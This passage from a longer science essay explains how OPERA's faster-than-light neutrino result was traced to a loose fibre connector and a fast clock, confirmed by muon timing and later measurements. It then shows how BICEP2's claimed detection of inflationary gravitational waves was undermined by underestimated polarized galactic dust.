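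The team could reproduce the effect by moving the connector. With the connector screwed in at certain wrong positions, the pulse registered about 74 nanoseconds late. The clock otherwise worked normally, receiving a pulse every millisecond and passing on the time, but it was running 73 nanoseconds behind, so every neutrino seemed to arrive early.

### A clock that ran fast

During the same shutdown the team also sent artificial signals into the detector exactly one millisecond apart and let the electronics record them like real events. The recorded intervals were 0.124 nanoseconds too long because the oscillator in the master clock was running fast by 0.124 parts per million.

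This mattered because the detector reset its time only at the start of each 0.6-second recording cycle, not at every pulse from the surface, and relied on the oscillator in between. Time stamps were correct at the start of a cycle, 37 nanoseconds late after 0.3 seconds and 74 nanoseconds late at the end. A late time stamp makes a neutrino look slower, so this fault partly cancelled the effect of the other one.

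The two faults explain why the numbers do not fall straight from about 58 nanoseconds to zero. In November the team had allowed 40,996 nanoseconds for the path from the surface to the master clock. The corrected figure was 72.6 nanoseconds higher. If nothing else had changed, the November result would have become

57.8 − 72.6 = −14.8 nanoseconds

so the neutrinos would have arrived almost 15 nanoseconds later than light. Adam and colleagues' final result was an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds. The drift of the clock, together with smaller changes in other terms, must therefore have added about 21.3 nanoseconds:

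57.8 − 72.6 + 21.3 = 6.5 nanoseconds

If the neutrinos had been spread evenly over the 0.6-second cycles, the drift alone would have added 37 nanoseconds on average. But they may not have been, because CERN's accelerator ran on a six-second cycle, exactly ten times as long, so its bursts could keep arriving at similar points in the detector's cycle. The short-pulse data fit this explanation. In that run, for which CERN had changed the accelerator's cycle, the same corrections took the early arrival from 62.1 nanoseconds to −1.9, so only about 9 nanoseconds were added back after the fibre correction.

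The final result had a statistical error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8, and lay well within one combined standard error of the speed of light. The team also raised the uncertainty for the fibre from 1.0 to 3.7 nanoseconds.

The correction called for caution because the team had looked for faults to explain an anomaly, and the two it found led to the answer that nearly every physicist expected, which is when people tend to stop looking. A more serious problem was that the December reading showed only that the fibre was badly connected in December 2011, and the last good reading was from 2007. If somebody had knocked the connector in November, after the last neutrinos had arrived, the fault would not have explained the anomaly.

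### Dating the fault with cosmic rays

The evidence about the date came from muons and from another detector, the Large Volume Detector (LVD). LVD is a set of 840 tanks of liquid that flashes when a particle crosses it. Physicists built it to detect neutrinos from exploding stars, and it had been running at Gran Sasso since 1992, in a hall about 160 metres from OPERA.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, produce muons when they hit the atmosphere. The mountain above the laboratory stops nearly all of these muons, especially those travelling horizontally through many kilometres of rock. But the rock is unusually thin in the direction of the town of Teramo, and a few very energetic muons get through. By chance, OPERA and LVD lie along that line. Roughly once every four days, a muon crosses OPERA and reaches LVD about half a microsecond later.

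Each detector records the time at which such a muon passes. The muons always take about the same time to travel between the halls, so a change in the measured time difference means that one of the clocks has shifted. The method needs neither CERN's beam nor the distance to CERN. In the joint paper *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) from both teams applied it to data that the two detectors had collected together on about 1,200 days since 2007.

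The teams exchanged only the times of their muon events and looked for pairs within one millisecond of each other. They found 1,637, hardly more than the 1,599 expected by chance. But 315 of the pairs were unrelated to CERN's beam and fell within the single microsecond where a horizontal muon should appear, where chance would produce only about one. The physicists also checked images of the events to confirm that the muons had travelled from one detector to the other. After removing a few doubtful events, they had 306 muons.

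LVD times each muon only to about 50 nanoseconds, but the average over many muons is far more precise. Agafonova and colleagues corrected for the fast oscillator and then found these average gaps.

| Period | Muons | Average gap between OPERA's time and LVD's (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
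| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

A larger gap means that OPERA's clock was further behind. The gap grew during 2008, stayed the same for more than three years, and shrank in 2012. Agafonova and colleagues compared the period from August 2008 to December 2011 with the periods before and after it, and found a difference of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds, which is eight times its error. The velocity measurement used neutrinos from 2009, 2010 and 2011, so OPERA's clock was late for all of them.

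The close match with the fibre reading is partly due to how the authors grouped the periods. From May to August 2008 the gap was 628 nanoseconds, about halfway between the earlier and later values, and they counted those months among the good ones. Without them, the difference is about 92 ± 9 nanoseconds, two standard errors above what the team measured in the fibre. Perhaps the connection slipped partway through that summer, or in more than one step. The paper is also inconsistent about when the longer gap began, giving May 2008 in its closing summary but August in its abstract and main analysis. Neither date affects the conclusion about the neutrinos, because only those from 2009 onward were counted.

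A change in the gap could have come from either clock, but LVD's three sections had separate clocks that stayed in step with each other throughout, and only OPERA had found a fault that appeared and disappeared with a connector. The muons also gave an independent value for the oscillator's drift. Cosmic muons arrive at random moments in the 0.6-second cycle, so the team could see how the gap changed over the cycle. It changed by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, which agrees with the 124 the team had measured directly.

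### Seven neutrinos in ICARUS

ICARUS also took data during the short-pulse run of autumn 2011, and released a timing result in March 2012. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) dates the run from 21 October to 4 November, whereas OPERA's team gives 22 October to 6 November. ICARUS recorded no neutrinos until 31 October because the advance signal for each pulse was initially wrong by 2 milliseconds.

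ICARUS detected seven neutrinos. Three interacted in the argon, and the other four hit the rock in front of the detector, producing muons that entered the argon. Light would have taken 2,439,098 nanoseconds to reach ICARUS, which is about 56 metres closer to CERN than OPERA is. On average, the neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0.

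Seven neutrinos were enough for ICARUS's measurement because its combined error was about 10 nanoseconds, and OPERA's early arrival was more than five times that. The comparison also helped locate OPERA's error, because the two teams shared much of their equipment. ICARUS relied on the same beam monitor and timing chain at CERN, the GPS link that OPERA had helped to set up, and OPERA's survey of the distance. If any of these had been wrong by 60 nanoseconds, ICARUS's neutrinos should have looked early as well. The ICARUS team had its own fibre from the surface, electronics and detector, and it had measured its fibre delay in December 2011 using OPERA's method.

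The ICARUS result therefore ruled out an error of more than about 10 nanoseconds in anything the two teams shared. That left the underground part of OPERA's timing chain, where the team had by then found the bad connection. ICARUS could have produced the same evidence without anyone opening OPERA's master clock.

### The repeat of May 2012, and MINOS

CERN sent more short pulses from 10 to 24 May 2012, at about six times the intensity of the autumn run. Four detectors at Gran Sasso timed the neutrinos: OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and Borexino, which was built to study neutrinos from the Sun. CERN also installed a system to monitor the timing signals at both ends. OPERA's team used it to track the fibre delay and the oscillator frequency, the two things that had gone wrong.

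The team also improved the detector's timing. It replaced the converter in the master clock with a faster one, so that dim light would no longer delay the pulse. It added a device that measured when each pulse from the surface arrived relative to the ticks of the master clock, which removed most of the ±25-nanosecond uncertainty in the autumn run. As a cross-check, it also timed the muons with the gas-filled chambers inside the detector's magnets, which were calibrated separately.

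Adam and colleagues analysed 104 events from the May run. The neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds early, well within the measurement uncertainty. Three of the events came from antineutrinos, which arrived 1.7 nanoseconds early, with a larger uncertainty. The four detectors' final results were as follows.

| Detector | Early arrival (ns) | Statistical error (ns) | Systematic error (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
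| OPERA | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| ICARUS | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Borexino | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| LVD | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

All four results agree with the speed of light, and their systematic errors are much larger than their statistical ones. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments depended on the same beam, the same GPS link and largely the same survey, and an error in any of these would have moved all four results together. OPERA's team put the uncertainty from the parts outside its own detector at 2.5 nanoseconds, which was most of its systematic error.

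MINOS, the American experiment, shared none of this equipment and had its own clocks. Its physicists improved their timing after OPERA's announcement and in 2015 published a measurement about 26 times as precise as their 2007 one. The measured neutrino speed exceeded that of light by 1.0 part per million, with an uncertainty of 1.1. OPERA's original claim of about 25 parts per million was far outside this margin of error.

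### The leak, the votes and the argument over going public

The public learned about the faults before OPERA was ready to announce them. On 22 February 2012 the journal *Science* reported on its news site, citing unnamed sources, that a bad fibre connection appeared to account for the 60 nanoseconds. CERN was more cautious the next day, saying that OPERA had identified two possible faults, one of which would increase the early arrival and the other reduce it, and that the team needed another run with short pulses to test them. About eleven weeks had passed since the first suspicious reading, and the last most physicists outside the collaboration had heard from OPERA was the confident November paper.

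Some delay was reasonable, because in December the team had a strange reading but no cause, and it took until mid-February to trace the effect to the connector. A premature retraction could also have been wrong, particularly since the oscillator pushed the result in the opposite direction. But in September the team had announced an unexplained anomaly on the grounds that others should know about it, and the same reasoning applied to an unexplained change of 73 nanoseconds in its own clock.

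In March the collaboration held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and Autiero. A majority, but less than two thirds, voted against them, and both resigned at the end of the month. The Gran Sasso laboratory had held a workshop on neutrino speed on 28 March, where the muon evidence was among the results.

The dispute was mostly about whether the checks should have come before the announcement. Ereditato defended announcing on the grounds that the team had already searched for a mistake for half a year and had then asked outsiders to test the measurement. Strassler was among those who thought the checks should have come first. Antonino Zichichi, an LVD physicist who had proposed the Gran Sasso laboratory in 1979, took a stricter view in his talk at the March workshop. He wrote in *Time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) that a theorist whose model fails loses nothing, whereas an experimenter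 whose result fails loses his reputation. "The more the result is interesting, the more we must be careful," he added, and he applied this even to confidential conversations with colleagues.

His example was the discovery of the muons from Teramo. In the 1990s his group had pointed LVD towards the centre of the galaxy and seen more muons than it expected from that direction. The group could have published a paper about a mysterious source in the galaxy, but it kept looking and found that the rock in that direction was thin, which let more muons through.

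The announcement did bring help. It led CERN to supply the short pulses and ICARUS to time its neutrinos, and the theorists' calculations gave everyone a reason to keep searching. Zichichi's rule would have prevented most of this help, and a group that tells nobody about a strange result also can't ask its neighbours for their muon data.

But the details of the error support the critics. OPERA's physicists did not need the outside help to find the bad connection. They found it by repeating a measurement they had first made in 2006. They would also have found the problem from the muons. Of the 306 muons, 190 had crossed the two detectors before the end of 2010, months before the first analysis showed neutrinos arriving early. The average gap between the times recorded at the two detectors had risen by about 90 nanoseconds between 2007 and 2009, and anyone who had plotted it by year could have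 seen that a clock had shifted.

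## What BICEP2 measured and why it was read as gravitational waves

Unlike OPERA's timing system, BICEP2's telescope worked as designed, but the team misidentified the source of the pattern it detected.

### Inflation and the gravitational waves it would leave

In 1980 the physicist Alan Guth proposed that the universe had expanded exponentially during a tiny fraction of its first second. This idea, known as inflation, would explain why opposite sides of the sky have almost exactly the same temperature even though light has not had time to travel from one to the other. Before inflation, the two regions would have been close enough for their temperatures to even out.

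Inflation would also explain where galaxies came from. According to quantum theory, every field fluctuates slightly, even in empty space. Normally these fluctuations quickly vanish, but inflation would have stretched them to enormous lengths first. Some regions would then have been slightly denser than others, and gravity would later have pulled the matter in the denser regions together into galaxies. The gravitational field should have fluctuated too, and inflation would have stretched its fluctuations into gravitational waves, ripples that alternately stretch and squeeze space.

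By 2014 cosmologists had confirmed several predictions about the density variations, for instance that they are almost equally strong at all scales. But other theories might make the same predictions, as the BICEP2 team acknowledged in its March preprint, *BICEP2 I* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014). Gravitational waves promised a more decisive test.

The ratio r compares the power of these gravitational waves with that of the density variations. Power is the square of a wave's height, so r = 0.20 would mean that the gravitational waves were about 45 per cent as high as the density variations. The strength of the gravitational waves depends on how fast the universe was expanding during inflation, and therefore on the energy at which inflation happened. That energy varies only as the fourth root of r, so even a rough value of r would fix it quite well. For r = 0.20, the energy would be near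 10¹⁶ GeV, about a trillion times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider.

### How a gravitational wave makes a swirl

The microwave background dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when electrons joined atoms and no longer kept scattering the light. The light an electron scatters is unpolarized if the incoming light is equally bright from all sides, but polarized if the incoming light is brighter from left and right than from above and below. Polarized means that the light's waves vibrate more in one direction than in others. A gravitational wave creates this kind of imbalance by stretching space in one direction, which cools the light travelling that way, and squeezing space at right angles to it, which warms the light travelling that way.

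Density variations also polarize the light, but only parallel or perpendicular to the direction in which the density wave travels, because that is the wave's only special direction. Around a hot or cold spot, the lines of polarization point towards the centre, like the spokes of a wheel, or form rings around it. Cosmologists call these patterns E-modes. A gravitational wave has a second special direction, the one in which it stretches space, so it can also polarize light at 45 degrees to its direction of travel. The lines then swirl clockwise or anticlockwise around the spot like a pinwheel, forming the B-modes.

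The B-modes from inflation should be strongest in patches about two degrees across, roughly four times the width of the full Moon. Patches of that size on today's sky correspond to about the farthest a gravitational wave could have travelled by the time the light was released. Shorter waves had already faded as the universe expanded, and longer ones had hardly begun to oscillate.

Chao-Lin Kuo of Stanford University, one of BICEP2's four leaders, called the swirling pattern "a unique signature of gravitational waves" in the university's press release, *Physicists Find Evidence of Cosmic Inflation* (Carey, 2014). This is true of the light when electrons last scattered it, because density variations could not have produced B-modes then. But the light then travelled for almost 14 billion years, the last part of the way through our own galaxy, and other things can produce B-modes during that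 journey.

| Source | How it produces B-modes | Where it is strongest | Brightness at different frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves from inflation | They stretch and squeeze space where the light last scatters | About 2 degrees | Same as the microwave background |
| Gravitational lensing | The gravity of galaxies and other matter bends the light and distorts its E-modes | About 0.2 degrees | Same as the microwave background |
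| Dust in our galaxy | Grains line up with the galaxy's magnetic field and give off polarized microwaves | Large patches, weakening gradually towards small ones | Brighter at higher frequencies |
| Synchrotron radiation | Fast electrons spiral around the galaxy's magnetic field | Large patches | Brighter at lower frequencies |

Lensing was the easiest of these to separate, because its signal is strongest at much smaller angular scales than the signal from inflation's gravitational waves. The South Pole Telescope's team found evidence of lensing B-modes in 2013. On 11 March 2014, six days before BICEP2's announcement, the POLARBEAR telescope's team reported detecting them directly in the B-modes' power spectrum, which gives the strength of the pattern at each angular scale. Jaffe (2014), a cosmologist on the team, noted that it had chosen very clean areas of sky to limit contamination from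 the galaxy.

Dust and synchrotron radiation are harder to separate by scale, but their brightness changes with frequency differently from that of the microwave background. Astronomers can therefore map the same patch of sky at several frequencies to tell how much of the signal comes from each source.

### A small telescope with one frequency

BICEP2 stood in a laboratory 800 metres from the South Pole, where the air is stable and contains very little water vapour, which emits microwaves that add noise. The telescope was a refractor with two plastic lenses and an opening 26.4 centimetres wide. It could not resolve detail finer than about half a degree, but the pattern it was built to detect was several times wider than that. A small telescope was also easier to cool and test. Liquid helium kept the lenses at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and a refrigerator kept the detectors at about a quarter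 of a degree above it.

The telescope had about 500 detectors, arranged in pairs. The two detectors in a pair observed the same point in the sky but responded to polarization at right angles to each other. Adding their signals gave the temperature at that point, and subtracting one from the other gave the polarization. The subtraction also removed most of the noise from the atmosphere, because the atmosphere's emission is almost unpolarized.

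From 2010 to 2012 the telescope scanned one patch of sky for about 590 days. The patch covered about 380 square degrees, just under one per cent of the sky, and lay in the "Southern Hole", a region where the team expected very little emission from the galaxy because older maps showed little dust there. But those maps showed only the dust's brightness, and the telescope was sensitive to its polarization. Faint dust can still produce a noticeable B-mode signal if enough of its light is polarized.

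All of BICEP2's detectors worked at 150 GHz, close to the frequency at which the microwave background is brightest. BICEP1, the team's previous telescope, had 98 detectors divided among 100, 150 and 220 GHz, and its data could only limit r to less than 0.70. BICEP2 mapped the sky more than ten times as fast, and its maps had a noise level of 87 billionths of a degree in each one-degree square. According to *BICEP2 II* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014), the paper on the instrument, these were the deepest maps of the background's polarization yet made at this scale.

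Observing at one frequency was reasonable for a first search. Noise falls with the square root of the number of detectors, so splitting 500 detectors equally among three frequencies would have made each map about 1.7 times as noisy. Until someone had found a signal, sensitivity seemed more useful than the ability to identify its source. But a B-mode of a given strength at 150 GHz looks the same whether it comes from dust or from the early universe, and collecting more data at that frequency can't reveal the difference. The team planned to add frequencies later, and its next instrument, the Keck Array, began observing at 100 GHz in the 2014 season.

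### Testing the instrument

The B-modes were so weak that small flaws in the telescope could have produced a similar signal. For example, if the two detectors in a pair pointed in slightly different directions, a difference in temperature between those points would look like polarization. The team measured each detector's response using a source on the ground. It then used a temperature map from Planck to calculate the false polarization that the main flaws would create, and removed it. Simulations based on the measured responses showed that the remaining false polarization was far smaller than the signal.

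The team also divided its data into halves in 14 different ways, made a map from each half, and subtracted one map from the other. Physicists call this a jackknife test. A pattern that is really in the sky should be the same in both halves and cancel. A flaw that affects one half more than the other should remain. The team compared, among other things:

- the first half of the observations with the second
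- scans to the left with scans to the right
- data taken with the Moon above the horizon and below it
- detectors near the centre of the instrument with those near the edge
- data taken with the telescope rotated to different angles about its line of sight.

The B-mode excess vanished in all 14 subtractions. The signal was up to ten times as strong as the noise, so even a fairly small contribution from a flaw of this kind would have shown up.

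Some flaws could affect both halves equally, so the team also compared BICEP2's maps with maps from other instruments. Multiplying two maps of the same patch point by point keeps what they have in common, while noise and faults in only one instrument average to zero. Combining BICEP2's maps with those from BICEP1, which had used a different type of detector, showed the excess at about three sigma. Early maps from the Keck Array showed it too, although its receivers closely resembled BICEP2's.

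These were strong tests, and the excess has survived them. But dust is in the sky, like the microwave background, so it would have appeared in both halves of every split and in the maps from all three instruments, which observed essentially the same patch. The other telescopes provided an independent check on the detectors but not on the assumption that the patch contained little polarized dust.

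### The headline result

The preprint reported more B-mode power at scales of about one to six degrees than lensing alone was expected to produce, with a significance of 5.2 sigma. A model that added gravitational waves fitted the data well, with r = 0.20 (+0.07/−0.05).

These uncertainties make r look only four standard errors above zero, but Ade and colleagues reported that the data disfavoured r = 0 at 7.0 sigma. The two figures are compatible because most of the uncertainty in r came from the possibility that this small patch happened to contain unusually strong or weak gravitational waves. If r were zero, there would be no waves to vary, so only noise and lensing could account for the excess. The data were about 34 billion times more probable with r = 0.20 than with r = 0.

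The result was also larger than expected. Clem Pryke of the University of Minnesota, another team leader, said they had been looking for a needle in a haystack and had found a crowbar. Gravitational waves should also slightly affect the temperature of the microwave background, and in 2013 the Planck team had used temperature data to put r below 0.11 with 95 per cent confidence. That limit relied on a standard model of the early universe, so it was less direct than a detection of B-modes.

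The preprint acknowledged the conflict. Because the team believed it had shown that dust could explain only a small part of the signal, it looked to cosmology for a solution. One possibility was that the strength of the density variations changed with scale in a more complicated way than the standard model assumes, which would relax the limit to 0.26. The team didn't claim this was the answer. More dust than the team expected would also have resolved the conflict, without new physics.

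### The case against dust

When the team planned its observations, published studies predicted that dust in the cleanest parts of the sky would add B-modes equivalent to an r of about 0.01 or less, which would have been negligible beside 0.20. But only the Planck team had a map of polarized dust that covered the patch, and it had not yet released it. Planck had made the map at higher frequencies, where dust is much brighter.

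The BICEP2 team therefore compared several models. The older ones generally combined maps of the dust's brightness with assumptions about the galaxy's magnetic field and about how much of the dust's light was polarized. The team added two models of its own based on Planck data. One, DDM1 (for "data-driven model"), used Planck's published dust brightness and assumed that 5 per cent of the light was polarized everywhere. For the other, DDM2, the team took polarization values from an image that the Planck team had shown in conference slides but not published. Such an image lacks the data, uncertainties and corrections that a published map would include. Yet the preprint described a version of this model as "perhaps the most likely to be close to reality".

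All the models predicted much less B-mode power than BICEP2 had found. The version of the paper that appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in June stated how much larger the dust signal would have to be to explain the whole excess: five to ten times what the models predicted. This sounds like a comfortable margin, but power grows with the square of the polarization. For DDM1, if p is the fraction of the dust's light that is polarized, the estimate of r left after subtracting the dust is approximately

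r = 0.20 − 13p²

If p is 5 per cent, r is 0.17; at 10 per cent r is 0.07, and at about 12.5 per cent it is zero. The discovery therefore depended on whether the dust in one small patch of sky was polarized by about 5 per cent or by 12 or 13, and no one had published a measurement of that.

The preprint gave three other reasons to doubt that dust was responsible. The first was that the measured pattern did not match any of the model dust maps when the team multiplied them together. A match would have been good evidence of dust, but the lack of one meant little because the models' magnetic fields were largely guesswork. A model with the right amount of dust but the wrong directions of polarization would not match the signal even if dust had caused it.

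The shape of the signal also seemed to favour gravitational waves. The excess was spread evenly over the patch and was strong at the expected scales, whereas dust should be strongest at the largest scales. When the team left out the largest scales, the estimate of r fell only from 0.20 to 0.19. But this argument relied on how dust behaves on average over large parts of the sky. The published paper acknowledged that nobody had investigated how much that behaviour varied between small, clean patches.

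The most direct test used BICEP1's maps at 100 GHz. If dust caused the whole excess at 150 GHz, its polarization relative to the microwave background should be about 2.4 times weaker at 100 GHz. The signal the two telescopes shared looked more like the microwave background. The preprint disfavoured dust at 2.2 sigma, which the published version reduced to 1.7. In 45 of 500 simulations (9%) in which dust produced the excess, the result looked even less like dust than the real one did. BICEP1's maps were too noisy to give a clearer result. The team had stronger evidence against synchrotron radiation, which is bright at low frequencies, because polarization maps at those frequencies from NASA's WMAP satellite hardly matched BICEP2's.

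The team calculated the 7.0 sigma without dust models, by comparing a sky with lensing alone to a sky with lensing and gravitational waves. It therefore measured their confidence that something besides lensing had produced B-modes. When the team subtracted the DDM2 model, r fell to 0.16 and the significance to 5.9 sigma. This subtraction treated the model as exact, so the 5.9 sigma included no uncertainty about the amount of dust. The team relied on the dust models and the 100 GHz comparison to attribute the excess B-modes to gravitational waves, and the published paper said that the chance of each model being right was "hard to assess".

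The preprint's conclusion was much more confident. It called gravitational waves the simplest remaining interpretation, and its final paragraph declared that "the long search for tensor B-modes is apparently over". (Tensor B-modes are those that come from gravitational waves.)

### The announcement of 17 March 2014

At least nine other telescopes were looking for the same signal, and the team kept its result secret until the announcement. John Kovac of Harvard, who led the project, told Steele (2015, *On the coverage of BICEP2*) that the results were "long overdue". The team had missed the deadline for a large astronomy conference in January, the next suitable one was months away, and he did not know how close the competitors were. The team announced the result by webcast and press conference, as the European Space Agency had done with Planck's first results a year earlier.

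On 17 March the team released the preprint and a large set of data, presented the result to scientists in a morning webcast, and held a press conference at noon. No journal had reviewed the paper, which was still marked "to be submitted to a journal TBD". Jaffe noted that only two papers were out, one on the results and one on the experiment. The detailed paper on instrumental errors was still in preparation. The released data allowed other physicists to repeat much of the analysis, but the most important dust data belonged to Planck.

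Kovac had expected perhaps a thousand visitors to the website. It received nearly seven million hits in the first day and crashed. Stanford also posted a video in which Kuo surprised Andrei Linde, one of the main developers of inflation theory, with the news at his front door, and they celebrated with champagne. The video had almost three million views within a year. Kovac had not known about the video, and complained to Steele that it left out the "cautions and caveats" that the team had agreed to use.

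The written announcements were hardly more cautious. Harvard's press release was titled "First Direct Evidence of Cosmic Inflation", and both it and Stanford's said the data made dust a "highly unlikely" explanation. In Carey's release, Linde called the results "a smoking gun for inflation". Cardiff University went further, announcing in *First direct evidence of cosmic inflation* (2014) that its physicists on the team had helped turn a scientific theory "into scientific fact". Unlike OPERA's physicists, BICEP2's team announced an interpretation along with the measurement, although the measurement was far more secure than the interpretation.

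Journalists had little chance to test the claim. Harvard gave fewer than a dozen reporters advance notice of the subject. One of them, Michael Lemonick, wrote his story for *Time* using only the outside experts Harvard had suggested. A Princeton cosmologist later pointed out to him that they were all theorists, poorly placed to judge an experiment. Lemonick agreed that he should have spoken to experimentalists who worked on the problem.

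According to Inside Science, a physics news service, people largely accepted the result for many days and began discussing its implications. At the end of April, CERN Courier's *BICEP2 finds evidence of cosmic inflation* (2014) still described it to physicists as the first direct evidence for inflation. Inside Science had found an early sceptic in David Spergel, a cosmologist at Princeton. Lemonick had not spoken to anyone at Princeton before the announcement because Harvard had asked him not to.

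## How galactic dust was shown to explain the BICEP2 signal

In May 2014 physicists began to question the image of polarized dust that the BICEP2 team had taken from Planck's conference slides and used as part of its case against dust. On 12 May the particle physicist Adam Falkowski reported a rumour on his blog, Résonaances, that the team had misread the image, counting light from distant galaxies as light from dust in our own galaxy. The team denied having admitted a mistake and stood by its paper. By the end of the month two groups of cosmologists had posted their own analyses.

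The objection concerned the polarization fraction of dust, which is its polarized light divided by all of its light. The sky also contains the combined light of distant galaxies, called the cosmic infrared background. These galaxies' light is polarized in random directions, so its polarization nearly cancels out, and the background adds to the total light but hardly any to the polarized light. Suppose a patch of sky gives off 100 units of light, of which 5 are polarized. If all of it comes from dust, the dust is 5 per cent polarized. If 60 units come from distant galaxies, the dust gives off only 40, and 5 out of 40 is 12.5 per cent. If dust were polarized at about that level, it would explain the whole BICEP2 excess.

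Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the Bicep2 Region*, concluded that the slide probably did include the infrared background. Planck's team had just published a map of polarization fractions, and the values looked higher than those on the slide. The published map left out the BICEP2 field because of noise and remaining systematic errors, so Flauger and colleagues corrected the slide, using Planck's map of dust brightness to remove the infrared background. This raised the average polarization fraction in the field from about 5 per cent to 16. When they allowed for uncertainty in the maps' zero levels, which matters a lot where the sky is faint, they got 11 per cent, with a likely range of 9 to 17.

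In DDM1, the simplest of the BICEP2 team's dust models, a dust polarisation fraction of 11 per cent would reduce r to about 0.04. At 16 per cent, the dust would produce more B-modes than BICEP2 detected.

The slide also mattered for the models that did not use it. The team's four older models had average polarization fractions between 4.9 and 5.7 per cent in this field, and DDM1 assumed 5 per cent. If the true fraction was two or three times higher, all of these models underestimated the dust signal. Their agreement had made the low dust estimate look well supported, but nobody had measured the polarization fraction they relied on. A study for a future satellite had put the uncertainty in that fraction at a factor of ten, or a factor of 100 in power.

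### Four estimates of the dust

Flauger and colleagues then estimated the dust in four ways.

| Estimate | How it worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New data-driven models | Multiplied Planck's map of dust brightness by the corrected polarization fraction | Few data on the direction of the polarization |
| Older models, rescaled | Raised the polarization in the BICEP2 team's older models to between 8 and 17 per cent | Magnetic fields still largely guesswork |
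| Hydrogen gas | Converted the amount of hydrogen in the field into polarized dust, using a relation that Planck's team had found elsewhere | Relation came from regions with more gas |
| Digitized slides | Read Planck's preliminary dust maps off the conference images | Unknown noise, so the authors used it only as a cross-check |

The new models required the direction of the dust's polarization. Dust grains also polarize starlight that passes through them, at right angles to the light they emit, so the researchers looked for stars behind the dust in the BICEP2 field. They found only seven usable measurements, two of them of the same star. To allow for the uncertainty, they built 96 versions of the models with different directions and zero levels.

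They also tested how digitizing distorted the dust pattern. They saved simulated maps as image files, pasted these into a presentation, converted it to a PDF, extracted the maps again and compared them with the originals. They then corrected for the distortion.

Cosmologists measure B-mode power in square microkelvin (µK²), a microkelvin being a millionth of a degree. To explain the excess without gravitational waves, dust had to contribute about 0.011 µK², give or take 0.003, at scales of roughly four degrees. The hydrogen method gave 0.015, give or take 0.010, at about two degrees, and the other methods gave similar results. The estimates were uncertain by about a factor of three, so gravitational waves could have produced part of the signal if the dust contribution was at the low end of the range, but dust and lensing could explain all of it if the contribution was at the high end.

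The four methods agreed, but all of them used preliminary Planck polarization results in some way, so an error in those results could have shifted all four estimates together. They showed that the BICEP2 team had been too confident in its estimate of the dust, but they could not provide a better one.

Flauger and colleagues also tested the argument that dust was unlikely because the observed pattern did not match any of the model dust maps. They found that the models matched one another poorly too. Even if one model had been exactly right, comparing the sky with another could have underestimated the dust by up to a factor of ten. This problem affected the BICEP2 team's preferred estimate of r after removing dust, 0.16, because the team had subtracted only the part of the DDM2 model that matched its own map. Subtracting all the power in that model gave 0.12, and 0.06 with the early data from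 the Keck Array.

Finally, Flauger and colleagues tested whether the BICEP data alone could distinguish dust from gravitational waves. They compared the models using chi-squared, the sum of the squared misfits between a model and the data, which is smaller for a better fit. For the five largest scales at 150 GHz, chi-squared was 1.1 for gravitational waves without dust and 1.7 for dust without gravitational waves. With all nine scales, dust fit better, at 7.2 against 8.5 for gravitational waves. Adding BICEP1's data at 100 GHz to the five largest scales gave 8.2 for gravitational waves and 9.9 for dust, but the gravitational-wave model's advantage came entirely from a single data point. They concluded that "no strong cosmological inference can be drawn at this time".

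### A fit with an unknown amount of dust

Mortonson and Seljak (2014), in *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes*, avoided the argument over the slide by using no estimate of the amount of dust. They assumed only that the dust's B-mode power falls by about a quarter each time the scale halves, as Planck's team had found across large parts of the sky. Their fit then allowed any amount of dust up to 0.03 µK² and any value of r.

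Dust without gravitational waves fitted BICEP2's data slightly better than r = 0.20 without dust. The best fits had a dust power of about 0.010 µK², close to the estimate from hydrogen. When Mortonson and Seljak added Planck's temperature data, they found r below 0.11 with 95 per cent confidence, compared with a limit of 0.13 from Planck's data alone.

BICEP2's improvement to this limit came from smaller scales, where lensing produces most of the B-modes. When the analysis used only BICEP2's five largest scales, where the gravitational-wave signal is strongest, the limit went back to 0.13. The analysis therefore gave little evidence against gravitational waves, but it showed that the claimed detection disappeared once the amount of dust was treated as unknown.

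Mortonson and Seljak also examined the team's most direct evidence against dust, the comparison between 100 and 150 GHz. The team had tested whether the signal had the colour of dust, but part of the signal came from lensing, which has the same colour as the microwave background. Even if dust caused all the rest, the total would look partly like the microwave background. Mortonson and Seljak recalculated the signal the two telescopes should share at the two most informative scales.

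| Scale | BICEP2 alone (µK²) | Expected in common if dust caused the excess | Expected in common without dust | Measured in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 degrees | 0.0086 | 0.0038 | 0.0086 | −0.0034 ± 0.0056 |
| About 2.4 degrees | 0.013 | 0.0062 | 0.013 | 0.025 ± 0.0065 |

A negative value can occur when noise in the two maps has opposite signs. The measurement favoured dust by about 3 units of chi-squared at four degrees, and the microwave background by about 5 at 2.4 degrees. Over all scales, it favoured the microwave background by about 2, or roughly 1.4 sigma. Neither explanation fitted either point well, probably because the two telescopes had weighted parts of the patch differently. The colour test therefore could not settle the question, and it had seemed stronger than it was partly because it left out lensing.

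### The published paper and Planck's measurement

The BICEP2 paper published in *Physical Review Letters* in June addressed some of this criticism. The team removed the DDM2 model and the 5.9 sigma result that depended on it. Including lensing in the colour test lowered the evidence against dust to 1.7 sigma. The team also acknowledged that the public data could not exclude dust bright enough to explain the whole excess.

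By June the team said it did not know how much dust there was. The headline figures of 0.20 and 7.0 sigma stayed the same, so a reader who compared only those would have missed this admission.

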